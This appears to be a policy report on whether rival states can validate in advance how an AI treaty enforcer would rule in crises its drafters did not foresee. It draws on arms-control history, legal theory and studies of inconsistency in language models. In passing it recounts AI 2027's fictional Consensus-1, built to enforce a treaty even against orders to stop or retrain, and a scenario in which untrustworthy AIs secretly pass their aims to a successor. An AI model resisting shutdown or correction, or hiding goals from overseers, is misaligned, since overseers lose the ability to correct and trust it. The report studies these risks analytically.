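# Whether an AI treaty enforcer's judgments in unforeseen situations can be validated in advance

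## What an AI treaty enforcer is and what a rival would have to know

An AI treaty enforcer is an AI system that applies a treaty's terms to events and can impose agreed consequences without a further decision by the states that signed it. No state has built one. The idea comes from writing on arms control and advanced AI, where several authors have sought to bind rival governments more firmly than a signature does. In the version that matters most for international security, the state ahead in AI (the leader) offers the enforcer as a guarantee of its own good conduct, and a second state (the rival) must decide whether to rely on it. Although the rival can read the treaty, it is harder for it to learn how the system would apply the terms in a crisis that the drafters did not foresee.

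### Why rivals distrust each other's promises

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that could foresee its outcome would do better to agree on a similar division without fighting. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell sorts the explanations for why bargaining still breaks down into two groups. Either the parties hide information from each other, or they cannot commit to the deal they would both prefer. Most formal work had concentrated on hidden information, but Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that it often explains long conflicts poorly.

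An invented example shows how the commitment problem works. Two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each has a one in two chance of winning a war today and would lose 10 by fighting, so each expects 40 from war. Any peaceful split that gives both more than 40 is better than fighting. But suppose that in a year one state's chance of winning will fall to one in ten. War will then be worth nothing to it (10 minus 10), and the rising state will be able to reopen the split and take everything. The rising state may sincerely promise not to, but nothing will hold it to that promise, so the declining state can expect 40 from fighting now and roughly zero from waiting. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee will lose its worth once the rising state dominates.

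Advanced AI could produce a shift of this kind quickly. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether the prospect of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to others. A milder worry is that a state that has fallen far behind has little means of enforcing a promise to share the economic gains from AI.

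Ordinary treaty designs do not help a rival much, because they leave enforcement to the parties. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from a nonprofit research institute, provides for sanctions and asset restrictions and, if those fail, for narrow cyber and military operations against offending facilities. A rival can use these powers against the leader only while it is strong enough to do so.

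### An AI as guarantor

Within a country, strangers sign contracts because courts and police enforce them. *Freeing Thucydides*, an online essay on how AI might end great-power rivalry, observes that no global institution has ever been able to enforce agreements between rival powers in this way, and proposes that AI could. An AI with control of weapons might offer strong guarantees, which no human institution can, that it will follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely.

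In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of the coming years, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce a treaty, even if someone later orders it to stop or tries to retrain it. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that can run only this system. Once most chips on each side have been replaced, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat a large part of its own infrastructure. An appendix treats the central technical step, aligning the AI to a treaty, as easy once developers can align very capable AI to a company's written specification.

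Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways AI systems might make binding commitments and describes a trade-off between credibility and flexibility. A device that reacts automatically to a sensor reading is credible because outsiders can easily understand it, but it can't adapt when something unpredictable happens. Automatic elements in nuclear deterrence have contributed to near-launches over details such as unusual weather. A capable agent can adapt to surprises, but its inner workings are opaque to the party that needs reassurance. The treaty enforcer is a capable agent, and the judgment that states would want it for is hard to inspect.

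### Treaty-following AI and its decision loop

The most developed proposal in this area, the law article *Treaty-Following AI*, is for something more modest than an enforcer. It describes agents that carry out their own government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Each state would deploy such agents for economic, military or intelligence work, and the treaty would be a built-in limit on which goals they accept and how they pursue them. The agents would have no legal duties of their own.

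The article sketches one way to build this with a reasoning model, a system that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, the agent checks the goal and its plan for treaty problems. If a provision might apply but it isn't clear that it does, the agent works through the plausible readings under the rules of interpretation that govern the treaty. If the text still leaves doubt, it may consult other international law or the rulings of an attached arbitral body, and it ranks the readings. It then estimates how likely the action is to breach the treaty and compares that estimate with a level of "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty may define. The agent goes ahead if the estimate is below that level, and refuses and looks for another route if it is above.

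A full legal study before every action would take too much computing power, so the article allows for shortcuts: a quick intuition about when analysis is worth the computation, a store of reasoning from earlier cases, or specialist agents that give legal advice on recurring questions.

Even this restrained design leaves much to the agent's judgment. The agent decides which readings are plausible and how probable a breach is, and it starts the careful analysis only if its legal intuition flags a possible problem. The article says independent human experts should keep final authority over interpretation, and suggests that negotiators stress-test the agents until they find the agents' readings acceptable.

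An enforcer would have to do more than a treaty-following agent, because it judges the parties as well as its own plans. It has to establish facts that one government disputes, decide whether they amount to a breach, weigh any excuse, and then act against a state that objects. When a treaty-following agent is unsure, it can decline to act and its government loses one action, but an enforcer has no equally harmless choice, because leaving the accused state alone decides the case in that state's favour.

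### How such a system acquires its conduct

Developers would start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved them. The resulting network can continue almost any text, including legal opinions, but it has not yet been trained for a particular job.

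Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples. For an enforcer, these might be several thousand imagined disputes, each paired with a ruling that both governments endorse. In reinforcement learning, the system produces its own rulings, a human or another model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of ruling more probable. A written specification guides this training. AI companies already publish such documents, under names like "constitution" or "model spec", and use them to shape their models' behavior. For an enforcer, the treaty would be the core of the specification, and the system could also be given the treaty's full text for each ruling.

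Engineers do not write an instruction for each kind of dispute. The governments could read every example, every score and every line of the training program and still not find the rule that the finished system applies to a case outside the examples, because that rule exists only as a joint effect of the parameters. *AI 2027* says that a company can write a specification and train a system on it but cannot check whether the training worked. The company can report only that the system seems to comply so far. Even if nobody cheated, the system may have learned to follow the specification in situations like those in training but behave differently in sufficiently new ones.

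### Verification and validation

Arms control already has methods for catching cheats. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that such methods work because trained people can check a physical measurement against an objective standard, and that nothing comparable exists for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

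That complaint covers two tasks, verification and validation in advance. Verification means checking that the system now running is the one the parties agreed on. Inspectors might compare a digital fingerprint of the parameters with that of a deposited copy, and seal the chips in tamper-resistant enclosures that both sides helped to design. The engineering is hard, but the inspectors know what they are looking for. Validation in advance means establishing, before anyone relies on the system, that its rulings will be acceptable. For the missiles, verification was nearly enough, because once inspectors knew a missile's type, they knew whether the treaty allowed it. With an enforcer, both governments could hold authentic copies of the parameters and still not know how the system would rule next year.

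*Freeing Thucydides* grants that inspecting a model's parameters does not by itself reveal how the model will behave. It argues that verification need only be good enough for an agreement, because the alternative may be a preemptive war or military inferiority within months. This is a fair point, since the rival needs only good reason, not certainty, to think that unacceptable rulings are improbable enough, and survivable enough, to make the deal better than its other options.

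This report assumes from here on that verification has succeeded and the enforcer is honestly built, meaning that the developers trained and installed it as both parties agreed, with no hidden instructions or secret changes. The assumption is generous. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, for example, two untrustworthy AI systems design the "consensus" successor and pass their own aims on to it. But if validation fails even for an honestly built system, better seals and more inspectors will not solve that problem.

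### A worked case: many small training runs

Suppose the leader and the rival sign a treaty that bans any "training run" above 10^27 operations (elementary calculations) and lets the enforcer cut power to a violator's data centres. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, South Korea uses a reference point of 10^26 operations, a tenth of that limit, to flag high-performance systems, and a Chinese framework uses roughly the same one.

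The key term, "training run", comes from the definitions section of a published draft treaty against superintelligence. *Article II* defines it as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters by gradient-based or other learning methods, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Then a cyberattack hits the leader's power grid and hospitals. The leader has 5,000 AI agents defending those networks. Each agent updates its parameters to learn from the intrusions it meets and sends the update to the others, which build on it. Each uses 4 × 10^23 operations to do this, or one 2,500th of the limit, so together they use 2 × 10^27, twice the limit. The leader claims self-defence, which no clause of the treaty covers. The rival replies that the leader's agents have become much more capable in a few days, which the limit exists to prevent.

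The borrowed definition does not settle whether there has been one computational process or 5,000. *Article II* adds chips together when they are networked to perform workloads jointly, but its definition of a training run has no matching rule. A lawyer could treat the missing rule as a gap to fill or as a choice to respect.

If the enforcer finds a breach and cuts the power, it may switch off the leader's defences during an attack. If it finds none, the leader learns that it can escape the limit by dividing the work, and the rival loses the protection it signed for. The enforcer might instead excuse the breach while the attack lasts, but then it must also decide whether the attack is real and when it has ended. A competent and honestly built system could make any of these rulings, and the rival wants to know before signing which one it would make.

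### The argument for doubt

The case against the rival's being able to know rests on five premises.

1. Some crises fall outside what the treaty's text settles.
2. In those crises the ruling depends on the enforcer's interpretive disposition, meaning the way it would rule on each possible combination of text, facts and context, including combinations it has never met.
3. Good results on the cases that the drafters foresaw fit several different dispositions.
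4. Neither tests nor inspection of the system exclude the dispositions that the rival would find unacceptable.
5. Narrower rules and escalation, the referral of a case to a human panel, do not remove the dependence on that disposition.

If all five hold, the rival cannot validate the enforcer's rulings in unforeseen situations in advance, however honestly the developers worked.

The premises do not carry equal weight. The third is almost a matter of arithmetic. Twenty yes-or-no disputes that no test has covered could be decided in 2^20 different ways, or just over a million, all consistent with every test result so far. This alone proves little, because the same count applies to a human judge and nobody thinks all the combinations are equally likely.

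*Treaty-Following AI* compares AI systems with human judges. We cannot read a judge's mind either, so we rely on consistency across similar cases and resistance to improper influence. The article also gives the reply that we have psychological and biological grounds for expecting a human judge's concepts to be close to those of the people who drafted the law, but may not be entitled to expect this of an AI system.

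So most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Someone who rejects it has to name evidence that makes the bad patterns improbable, as a shared human background does for judges. That evidence could come from tests, the system's internals or knowledge of how training carries over to new cases. The fifth premise can be attacked differently, because it denies only that safeguards *remove* the dependence, and the rival may be satisfied if they limit the damage from a bad ruling. An enforcer that could only stop the 5,000 agents from exchanging updates for two days would still have to decide whether they were conducting one training run, but a wrong answer would no longer shut down the leader's data centres.

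## Situations a treaty does not foresee, and what a correct ruling would be

The argument for doubt assumes that a treaty's text does not settle some crises. Lawyers rarely dispute this about legal texts in general. *Article 31*, a commentary on the main rule of treaty interpretation, opens by conceding that no human drafter can write a text that never raises doubts about its meaning. It is less clear how far legal methods can resolve those doubts, and whether a ruling on what they leave open can be right or wrong at all.

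### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of why rules leave some cases unsettled. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of general words "open texture". People agree on the familiar cases because similar ones keep coming up. In borderline cases, there are reasons both for and against using the word, and no convention decides between them. Rules of interpretation can reduce this uncertainty but can't remove it, because they also use general words.

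Hart traced the problem to two handicaps. Lawmakers do not know every combination of facts the future will bring, and as a result their aims are partly unsettled. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet mattered more than driving there, but had not considered whether it mattered more than children's pleasure in toy cars. A judge who later rules on a toy car has to weigh the two, and so completes the original aim rather than discovering it. The unsettled aim is the more serious handicap for an enforcer, which can gather facts when a crisis comes but can't follow an intention that neither government formed.

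Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the Harvard Law Review in 1958, thought the problem went further. He insisted that a rule's language alone could never determine a legal outcome, as Schauer recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). His counterexample was a working military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule should keep it out. If Fuller was right, a case can be doubtful even when every word of the rule is clear, so an enforcer can't recognise unforeseen cases just by looking for doubtful words.

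### Why treaties stay incomplete

Economists use the term "complete contingent contract" for an agreement that specifies what each party must do in every possible state of the world. Real agreements fall short of this. O'Keefe gives several reasons in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on legal tools for agreements that have to survive the arrival of advanced AI. Negotiation takes time and money and can damage goodwill. A proud seller, for example, may take offence at a clause about his own bad faith. People also neglect bad outcomes, even fairly likely ones. Finally, drafters can't be sure how a court will apply a detailed clause. If a clause excuses a seller whose costs rise by more than 127 percent, for instance, the court may be unable to measure those costs.

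O'Keefe also distinguishes three kinds of ignorance. Someone tossing a coin does not know the result but knows both possibilities, so two clauses would cover them. Someone rolling a die with an unknown number of sides does not know whether a seven is possible. A traveller who has never been to Uzbekistan can be certain of going there and still not know what to expect. Writing a clause for each possibility works well only for the first kind, and agreements about advanced AI involve all three.

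*Contracting around International Uncertainty* finds, in a random sample of agreements, that states use fixed end dates more when they are less sure of the future. States also leave terms vague on purpose, which *The Continent of International Law* (2016) argues is a rational choice. Two governments may agree on a ban but disagree about exactly what it covers, and a vague word lets them sign anyway. If one of them tries to validate an enforcer by asking how it would read that word, the answer would reopen a point that the negotiators had left unsettled in order to get a treaty at all.

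O'Keefe proposes leaving some decisions to people who will know more later, and constraining those people with standards set beforehand, using tools such as renegotiation clauses and arbitration. An AI enforcer resembles these tools because it would decide once the facts of the crisis were known, but its training would already have fixed how it weighs them. Governments that renegotiate, by contrast, bring the aims they have formed since signing.

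### Four kinds of unforeseen case

With small changes, the crisis over the leader's 5,000 defensive agents can put the treaty's text in doubt in four ways.

The simplest unforeseen situation is one where a term in the treaty is vague, as in Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park but doesn't settle whether a toy car is a vehicle. The 5,000 agents could count as one "training run" because they share their updates, or as 5,000 because each also learns from its own intrusions.

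The treaty has no clause on emergencies, so the enforcer has no wording to interpret when the leader pleads self-defence. It could take the silence to mean that no exceptions are allowed, or it could add an exception on the ground that the drafters would have thought it too obvious to write down.

Provisions can also conflict. Suppose another article requires each party to protect its most capable models from theft, the attackers are trying to copy one of these models, and only agents that keep learning can stop them. The leader will breach the limit if the agents keep learning, and will breach the security article if they stop. Both articles are clear, and the drafters could have reread them without noticing the conflict, because it arises only in this combination of facts.

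Finally, changed circumstances can defeat a treaty's purpose even when its wording is clear. Suppose the agents discover a training method that needs a hundredth of the computation. The leader can then repeat the exercise with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of the limit, and gain as much capability as before. This is not a breach under any reading of "training run", although the limit exists to prevent such gains.

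International law has a doctrine for such changes, but it would not help the rival much. Under Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state may withdraw from a treaty or suspend it if an unforeseen change has removed an essential basis of its consent and radically transformed the obligations still to be performed. O'Keefe quotes a scholar's finding that no state had ever won a court case with this argument. Even if the rival won, it could only leave or suspend the treaty, not change the limit. American contract law is more generous, but a judge still has to decide whether the change destroyed a basic assumption of the deal. The law excuses a shipowner from sailing when rebels threaten to sink every ship bound for the port, but not when the closure of the Suez Canal lengthens a voyage from 10,000 to 13,000 miles.

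### How international law would have an interpreter proceed

Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention set out the general method for interpreting treaties. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that these rules also apply as customary law to states that never ratified the convention, such as the United States.

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and related agreements that the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter also takes into account what the parties have agreed since, how they have applied the treaty in practice, and other rules of international law that bind them. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning prevails.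 Article 32 lets the interpreter consult the drafting history and the circumstances of signing, either to confirm a reading or to find one when Article 31 leaves the meaning obscure or leads to an absurd result. If a treaty is authentic in several languages, the interpreter presumes under Article 33 that the texts mean the same and, if a difference persists, adopts the reading that best reconciles them in view of the object and purpose.

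An enforcer could follow every step of interpretation for the 5,000 agents and still not reach a single answer. The doubt comes from the special meaning the treaty gives "training run". The context includes a rule on networked chips but no matching rule for training runs, and lawyers can read that omission as either accidental or deliberate. The purpose of preventing sudden gains in capability supports the rival, but if the preamble also mentions the security of both parties, the leader can appeal to purpose too. There is no later practice because no such case has come up. The drafting history doesn't help either, because the negotiators never discussed agents that learn while they work. If the word for "process" suggests a joint undertaking in one official language and a single computation in the other, the interpreter has to go back to the treaty's purpose, to which both sides already appeal.

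*Treaty-Following AI* distinguishes the "best" reading of a treaty, which a neutral judge would reach, from a "defensible" one, which a government's own lawyers would argue for. It predicts that states will want their own agents to lean at least somewhat towards the defensible reading that suits them. An enforcer that both sides rely on must be neutral, but neutrality does not determine a ruling when the considerations a neutral judge would weigh are evenly balanced.

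### The dispute over "other physical principles"

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither side would have to keep building more missiles to get past the other's. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V, reproduced in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms.

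The drafters knew that other devices might one day replace this equipment. In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the heads of the two delegations initialled Statement D, under which the parties would discuss specific limits if anyone created ABM systems based on "other physical principles".

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and his proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative. On October 6, 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles and restricted only their deployment. Earlier official statements had applied Article V of the treaty to systems based on any technology.

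On the traditional or narrow reading, the word "currently" shows that the definition covers later equipment too, so Article V bans testing a laser in space just as it bans testing an interceptor there. Statement D deals with new kinds of fixed, land-based system, which the parties may create but not deploy without further agreement. On the broad reading, the articles cover only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972, and Statement D alone governs the rest. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), which favours the broad reading, argues that Statement D would be superfluous if the articles already covered future systems.

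Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, wrote to McFarlane the day after the broadcast. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a memorandum with the same title as the later paper, Nitze called the legal question ambiguous. According to the negotiating record, the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems in 1972, and the Soviets had resisted and only reluctantly accepted a limit on deployment. By 1985 each government wanted the reading the other had once preferred.

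Nitze also saw that the method of interpretation mattered beyond this one dispute. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, and that accusation relied on reading one clause in the light of the whole treaty. The Soviet defence relied on the clause's words alone. An enforcer that consistently read for the treaty's general purpose would have condemned both the Soviet radar and the American space tests, while one that consistently read sentences in isolation would have allowed both.

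The Soviets said that the American programme would violate the treaty, and Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in 1972, complained that the new reading would gut it. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reports that criticism from European allies led Secretary of State George Shultz to promise that the United States would keep to the narrow reading in practice, although he thought the broad one fully justified.

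The Senate also objected because it had consented to the treaty based on what officials told it in 1972. Biden and Ritch, who recount the dispute in *The Treaty Power*, took part in it as opponents of the change. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, relied on classified records of the negotiations and at first claimed that the 1972 Senate hearings also supported the broad reading. He later withdrew the claim about the hearings and blamed young lawyers on his staff. Senator Sam Nunn studied both sets of records and rejected Sofaer's account of each. Congress then blocked any test that only the broad reading would have allowed. In 1988, when the Senate approved a different missile treaty, it added a condition that the United States must interpret that treaty as the President and the Senate had both understood it at the time of consent. Malamud (1993), in *U.S. to Adhere to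 "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*, reports that the Clinton administration declared the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty correct. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*).

The narrow reading still left some doubt, because the word "component" is vague on either reading. In a conversation recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze and the lawyer John Rhinelander agreed that the central issue was what counts as a component. They discussed a Soviet suggestion to set a capability threshold for each new technology, much as the treaty already did for radars.

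Suppose the superpowers had trained an enforcer in 1972, and the United States had then tested a laser weapon in space in 1986. The enforcer should probably have found a breach. The word "currently", the 1972 hearings and thirteen years of official statements all support the narrow reading. So does later practice. Both states had followed that reading for fifteen years when the Los Angeles Times published *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, although a state may have reasons other than law for not testing. But an enforcer with access to the secret negotiating papers would also have found evidence that the Soviets had never wanted to be bound so tightly. Its ruling might have depended on which documents the two governments supplied.

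The enforcer's ruling would also have depended on what it had learned from its training cases, most of which would have involved the equipment of the day. On those cases, a system that had learned to apply the ban to missiles, launchers and radars would have agreed with one that had learned to apply it to anything that shoots down missiles. The trainers could have added a hypothetical case involving a laser, since Statement D shows that the two delegations were thinking about new technology. But the delegations would then have had to agree on the right answer.

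### What would make a ruling correct

To validate rulings in advance, the rival needs a standard to compare them with. One candidate is the best legal reading, the ruling a neutral judge would reach under the Vienna rules. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on what either government wants. In the ABM dispute it favours the narrow reading, though not conclusively. For the 5,000 agents, a panel of neutral experts would probably split, and a test could then measure only how many agreed with the enforcer.

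A ruling might instead be correct if it matches what the parties would have agreed had they foreseen the case. This idea is natural in contract law. O'Keefe gives the example of a man who rented neon signs before wartime lighting restrictions made them useless, and who would surely have made a different deal had he known. In the agents' case, the two governments might have allowed emergency updates up to a cap, on condition that the leader deleted them afterwards. That would be a sensible bargain, but the actual treaty has no such clause, and an enforcer that imposed one would be writing law. In the ABM case, the bargain also depends on whether the imagined negotiators of 1972 foresee only the laser or also that the United States would one day want to test it, and no evidence can show which version is right.

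The last candidate is what both parties accept afterwards, which can at least be observed. Washington and Moscow later had to separate defences against shorter-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty allowed, from those it limited. Under the agreements described in *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation*, interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second were exempt from the limits if neither side tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. For faster interceptors, each country still had to judge compliance for itself. Negotiators on both sides accepted these numbers, although nobody could have derived them from the 1972 text.

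However, acceptance comes too late to test the enforcer before the treaty is signed, and it depends on power as well as the ruling's merit. A state whose data centres are offline may accept a bad ruling because it can't resist, and a stronger state may reject a good one. The rival could try to predict what both sides would accept, but it would then have to predict the behaviour of two governments as well as the enforcer's.

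### Whether hard cases have right answers

Hart thought that in borderline cases the law leaves judges a choice between open alternatives. In his view, a judge can choose well or badly and should give reasons, but no answer is the only correct one. Ronald Dworkin spent much of his career arguing that even these cases have a single correct answer.

One of Dworkin's favourite examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889. A young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the will, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that this principle was already part of the law, along with many others, and that the right answer in a hard case follows from whichever set of principles best fits and justifies the legal record as a whole. He imagined a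 judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and skill, who could find that answer. Real judges disagree, but Dworkin held that this does not prove there is no right answer. He added that if judges simply chose, the loser would suffer under a rule made after the event. Hart eventually agreed that law contains principles, but held that they too sometimes conflict or fail to settle a case, and that judges must then make a little new law.

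Dworkin's view is harder to apply between rival states than within one country. It works best where a long record of statutes and judgments expresses a shared political morality, and a new treaty between hostile governments has little such record. Dworkin allowed that legal systems with less material to draw on might produce more ties, cases in which neither side has the stronger legal argument.

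If Hart is right about a case such as the 5,000 agents, the rival can't demand that the enforcer rule accurately, because there is no correct ruling. It can still demand predictability, meaning that someone given a description of the case can forecast the ruling. If Dworkin is right, a correct ruling exists, but that hardly helps the rival, because nobody can supply the correct rulings in advance and the two governments' lawyers would dispute any attempt to do so.

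Even on Hart's view, a ruling can be wrong. Hart observed that under a law requiring a "fair rate", some prices would be so high or so low that they would defeat any aim the lawmakers could have had. Similarly, an enforcer that treated ordinary email traffic as a training run would be wrong. The rival can therefore ask that the enforcer stay within the range of defensible readings, but within that range it can only ask to know which reading the enforcer will choose.

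The rival has to foresee the enforcer's rulings and then decide whether it could accept them, since an enforcer that always sided with the leader would also be perfectly predictable. The parties could easily make rulings foreseeable by fixing the meaning of each term. For example, they could train the enforcer to count every separately started process as a separate run, whatever the circumstances. Hart called this formalism and warned that it achieves certainty by settling future cases blindly. The rival would know exactly how the enforcer would rule on the 5,000 agents, but so would the leader, which could then plan its next training programme as 5,000 separate processes.

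## How trained models read unclear rules

Governments want an enforcer for crises that call for judgment, so they will leave some terms open, even though fixing the meaning of every term could make it predictable. According to the second premise of the argument for doubt, rulings on open terms depend on how the enforcer is disposed to interpret them. That would hardly matter if all competent systems read unclear rules alike, because the rival could then learn what to expect from any of them. Researchers have tested whether different language models do so by giving them the same rules and facts. Most of the experiments use American law or AI companies' own rulebooks, and few involve treaties.

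### The mapping from a case to a ruling

An interpretive disposition can be written as a function, D(text, facts, context) = ruling. The text is the treaty with its annexes, the facts are the events as the enforcer has established them, and the context is everything else the system receives, such as the wording of the question, the two governments' submissions and the order in which they arrive. Because language models usually pick their words partly by chance, D more precisely gives each possible ruling a probability. For the leader's 5,000 defensive agents, it might give a finding of breach a probability of 0.7 and a finding of no breach 0.3.

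The system's parameters and settings fix this mapping for all inputs, including crises that nobody has imagined. The rival can find its value for a single case by running the system on a description of that case. To anticipate the system's judgments in other cases, the rival would want to know three general properties: leaning, stability and sensitivity.

Leaning is the enforcer's tendency to read the treaty's bans broadly or narrowly. An enforcer that counts the 5,000 agents as one training run may also treat other doubtful operations as covered. Stability is how consistent its ruling remains when the same case is resubmitted or reworded without changing its substance. Sensitivity is how much the ruling changes with facts that should not affect it, such as which government filed the complaint.

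### Competent models lean different ways

Capable models can give very different answers to an old problem in contract law. A seller who has promised something to a buyer receives a better offer, and would profit from taking it even after compensating the buyer in full. Some lawyers see nothing wrong with breaking the contract, because they regard it as an option to perform or pay. Others regard it as a moral promise. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 answers to this problem from five leading models. Without further instructions, GPT-5 advised breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. Every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so the gap probably reflects different views of what a contract is.

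Rizner works for a legal-software company, and advising a client is a different job from ruling between two parties. But an enforcer would face a similar choice between treating the limit of 10^27 operations as a prohibition and treating it as a threshold above which a state must pay. The models advised breach an average of 8.9 percentage points more often when the contract fixed the damages in advance. Treaty drafters who list a penalty to deter breaches might therefore make the enforcer more tolerant of them.

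The rulebooks that AI companies use to train their models are a closer parallel to a treaty. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that such rulebooks leave open. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversation, drew pairs at random, and had models write requests that forced a trade-off between the two values. Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 of these requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value, using scales that Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, had written for each request. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the twelve diverged substantially on over 70,000.

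Different companies train on different rulebooks, so part of this spread comes from differences in the rules rather than in how models interpret them. But five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the same published specification, also disagreed strongly on 26,295 requests. Zhang and colleagues then gave that specification to three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked whether 5,000 answers complied with it. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Since the judges found fault with about 40% of answers on average, they would have agreed on about 52% by chance. The researchers examined the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the text rather than oversights.

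In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer under review supplied one that contained no false statements. The answer complied with the specification according to o3, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omission broke the specification's requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, an answer explained how banks assess loans without warning that it was not professional advice. This time o3 found a violation and Claude did not.

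Claude found fault with 48.1% of all answers and o3 with only 35.5%, so a rival that knew only these totals would have guessed wrong about the loan case. No judge was consistently strict or lenient, so how often a judge finds fault overall is a poor guide to a single ruling. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the figures overstate how often models would disagree about everyday ones, but unforeseen crises are likely to resemble the difficult requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find passages that need clearer wording. Treaty drafters could do the same, at least for the conflicts they manage to generate.

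### The same case put twice

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and a paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names because models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The researchers then asked the three models 20 times which party should win each case. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero.

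Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the 500 questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The o1 model, whose temperature users cannot lower, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received. One possible cause of the inconsistency is that a provider's machines add numbers in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding. The questions with inconsistent answers were mostly different for each model. Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 all gave both answers on only 24 questions, about twice as many as expected by chance.

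A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed only in how the model weighed the arguments. One case depended on whether a limit on advertising was "no more extensive than is necessary", and each model sometimes answered that it was and sometimes that it was not. Hart would have expected good reasons on both sides in borderline cases, and a split court is a fair sign that a case is borderline.

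In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model giving only one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the debate through which people usually settle meanings. Someone who read only that answer would not learn that the next run might favour the other party. Courts also choose one reading, but their rulings have identifiable authors, follow recognisable procedures and can be appealed. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often models do this. One risk it lists is that a model may fix the meaning of a term whose openness had allowed people with different aims to cooperate. Governments that left a treaty term vague so that both could sign would lose that vagueness at the enforcer's first ruling. The enforcer could instead report how many of its runs favoured each reading, but it would still have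 to cut the power or leave it on.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention starts from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms, and some American judges have begun to ask language models for the ordinary meaning of words in statutes and contracts. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation device in a car is an "accessory". They worded each question in nine ways, for example by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes", or by asking whether the model disagreed that the policy covered the loss. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment under all nine wordings.

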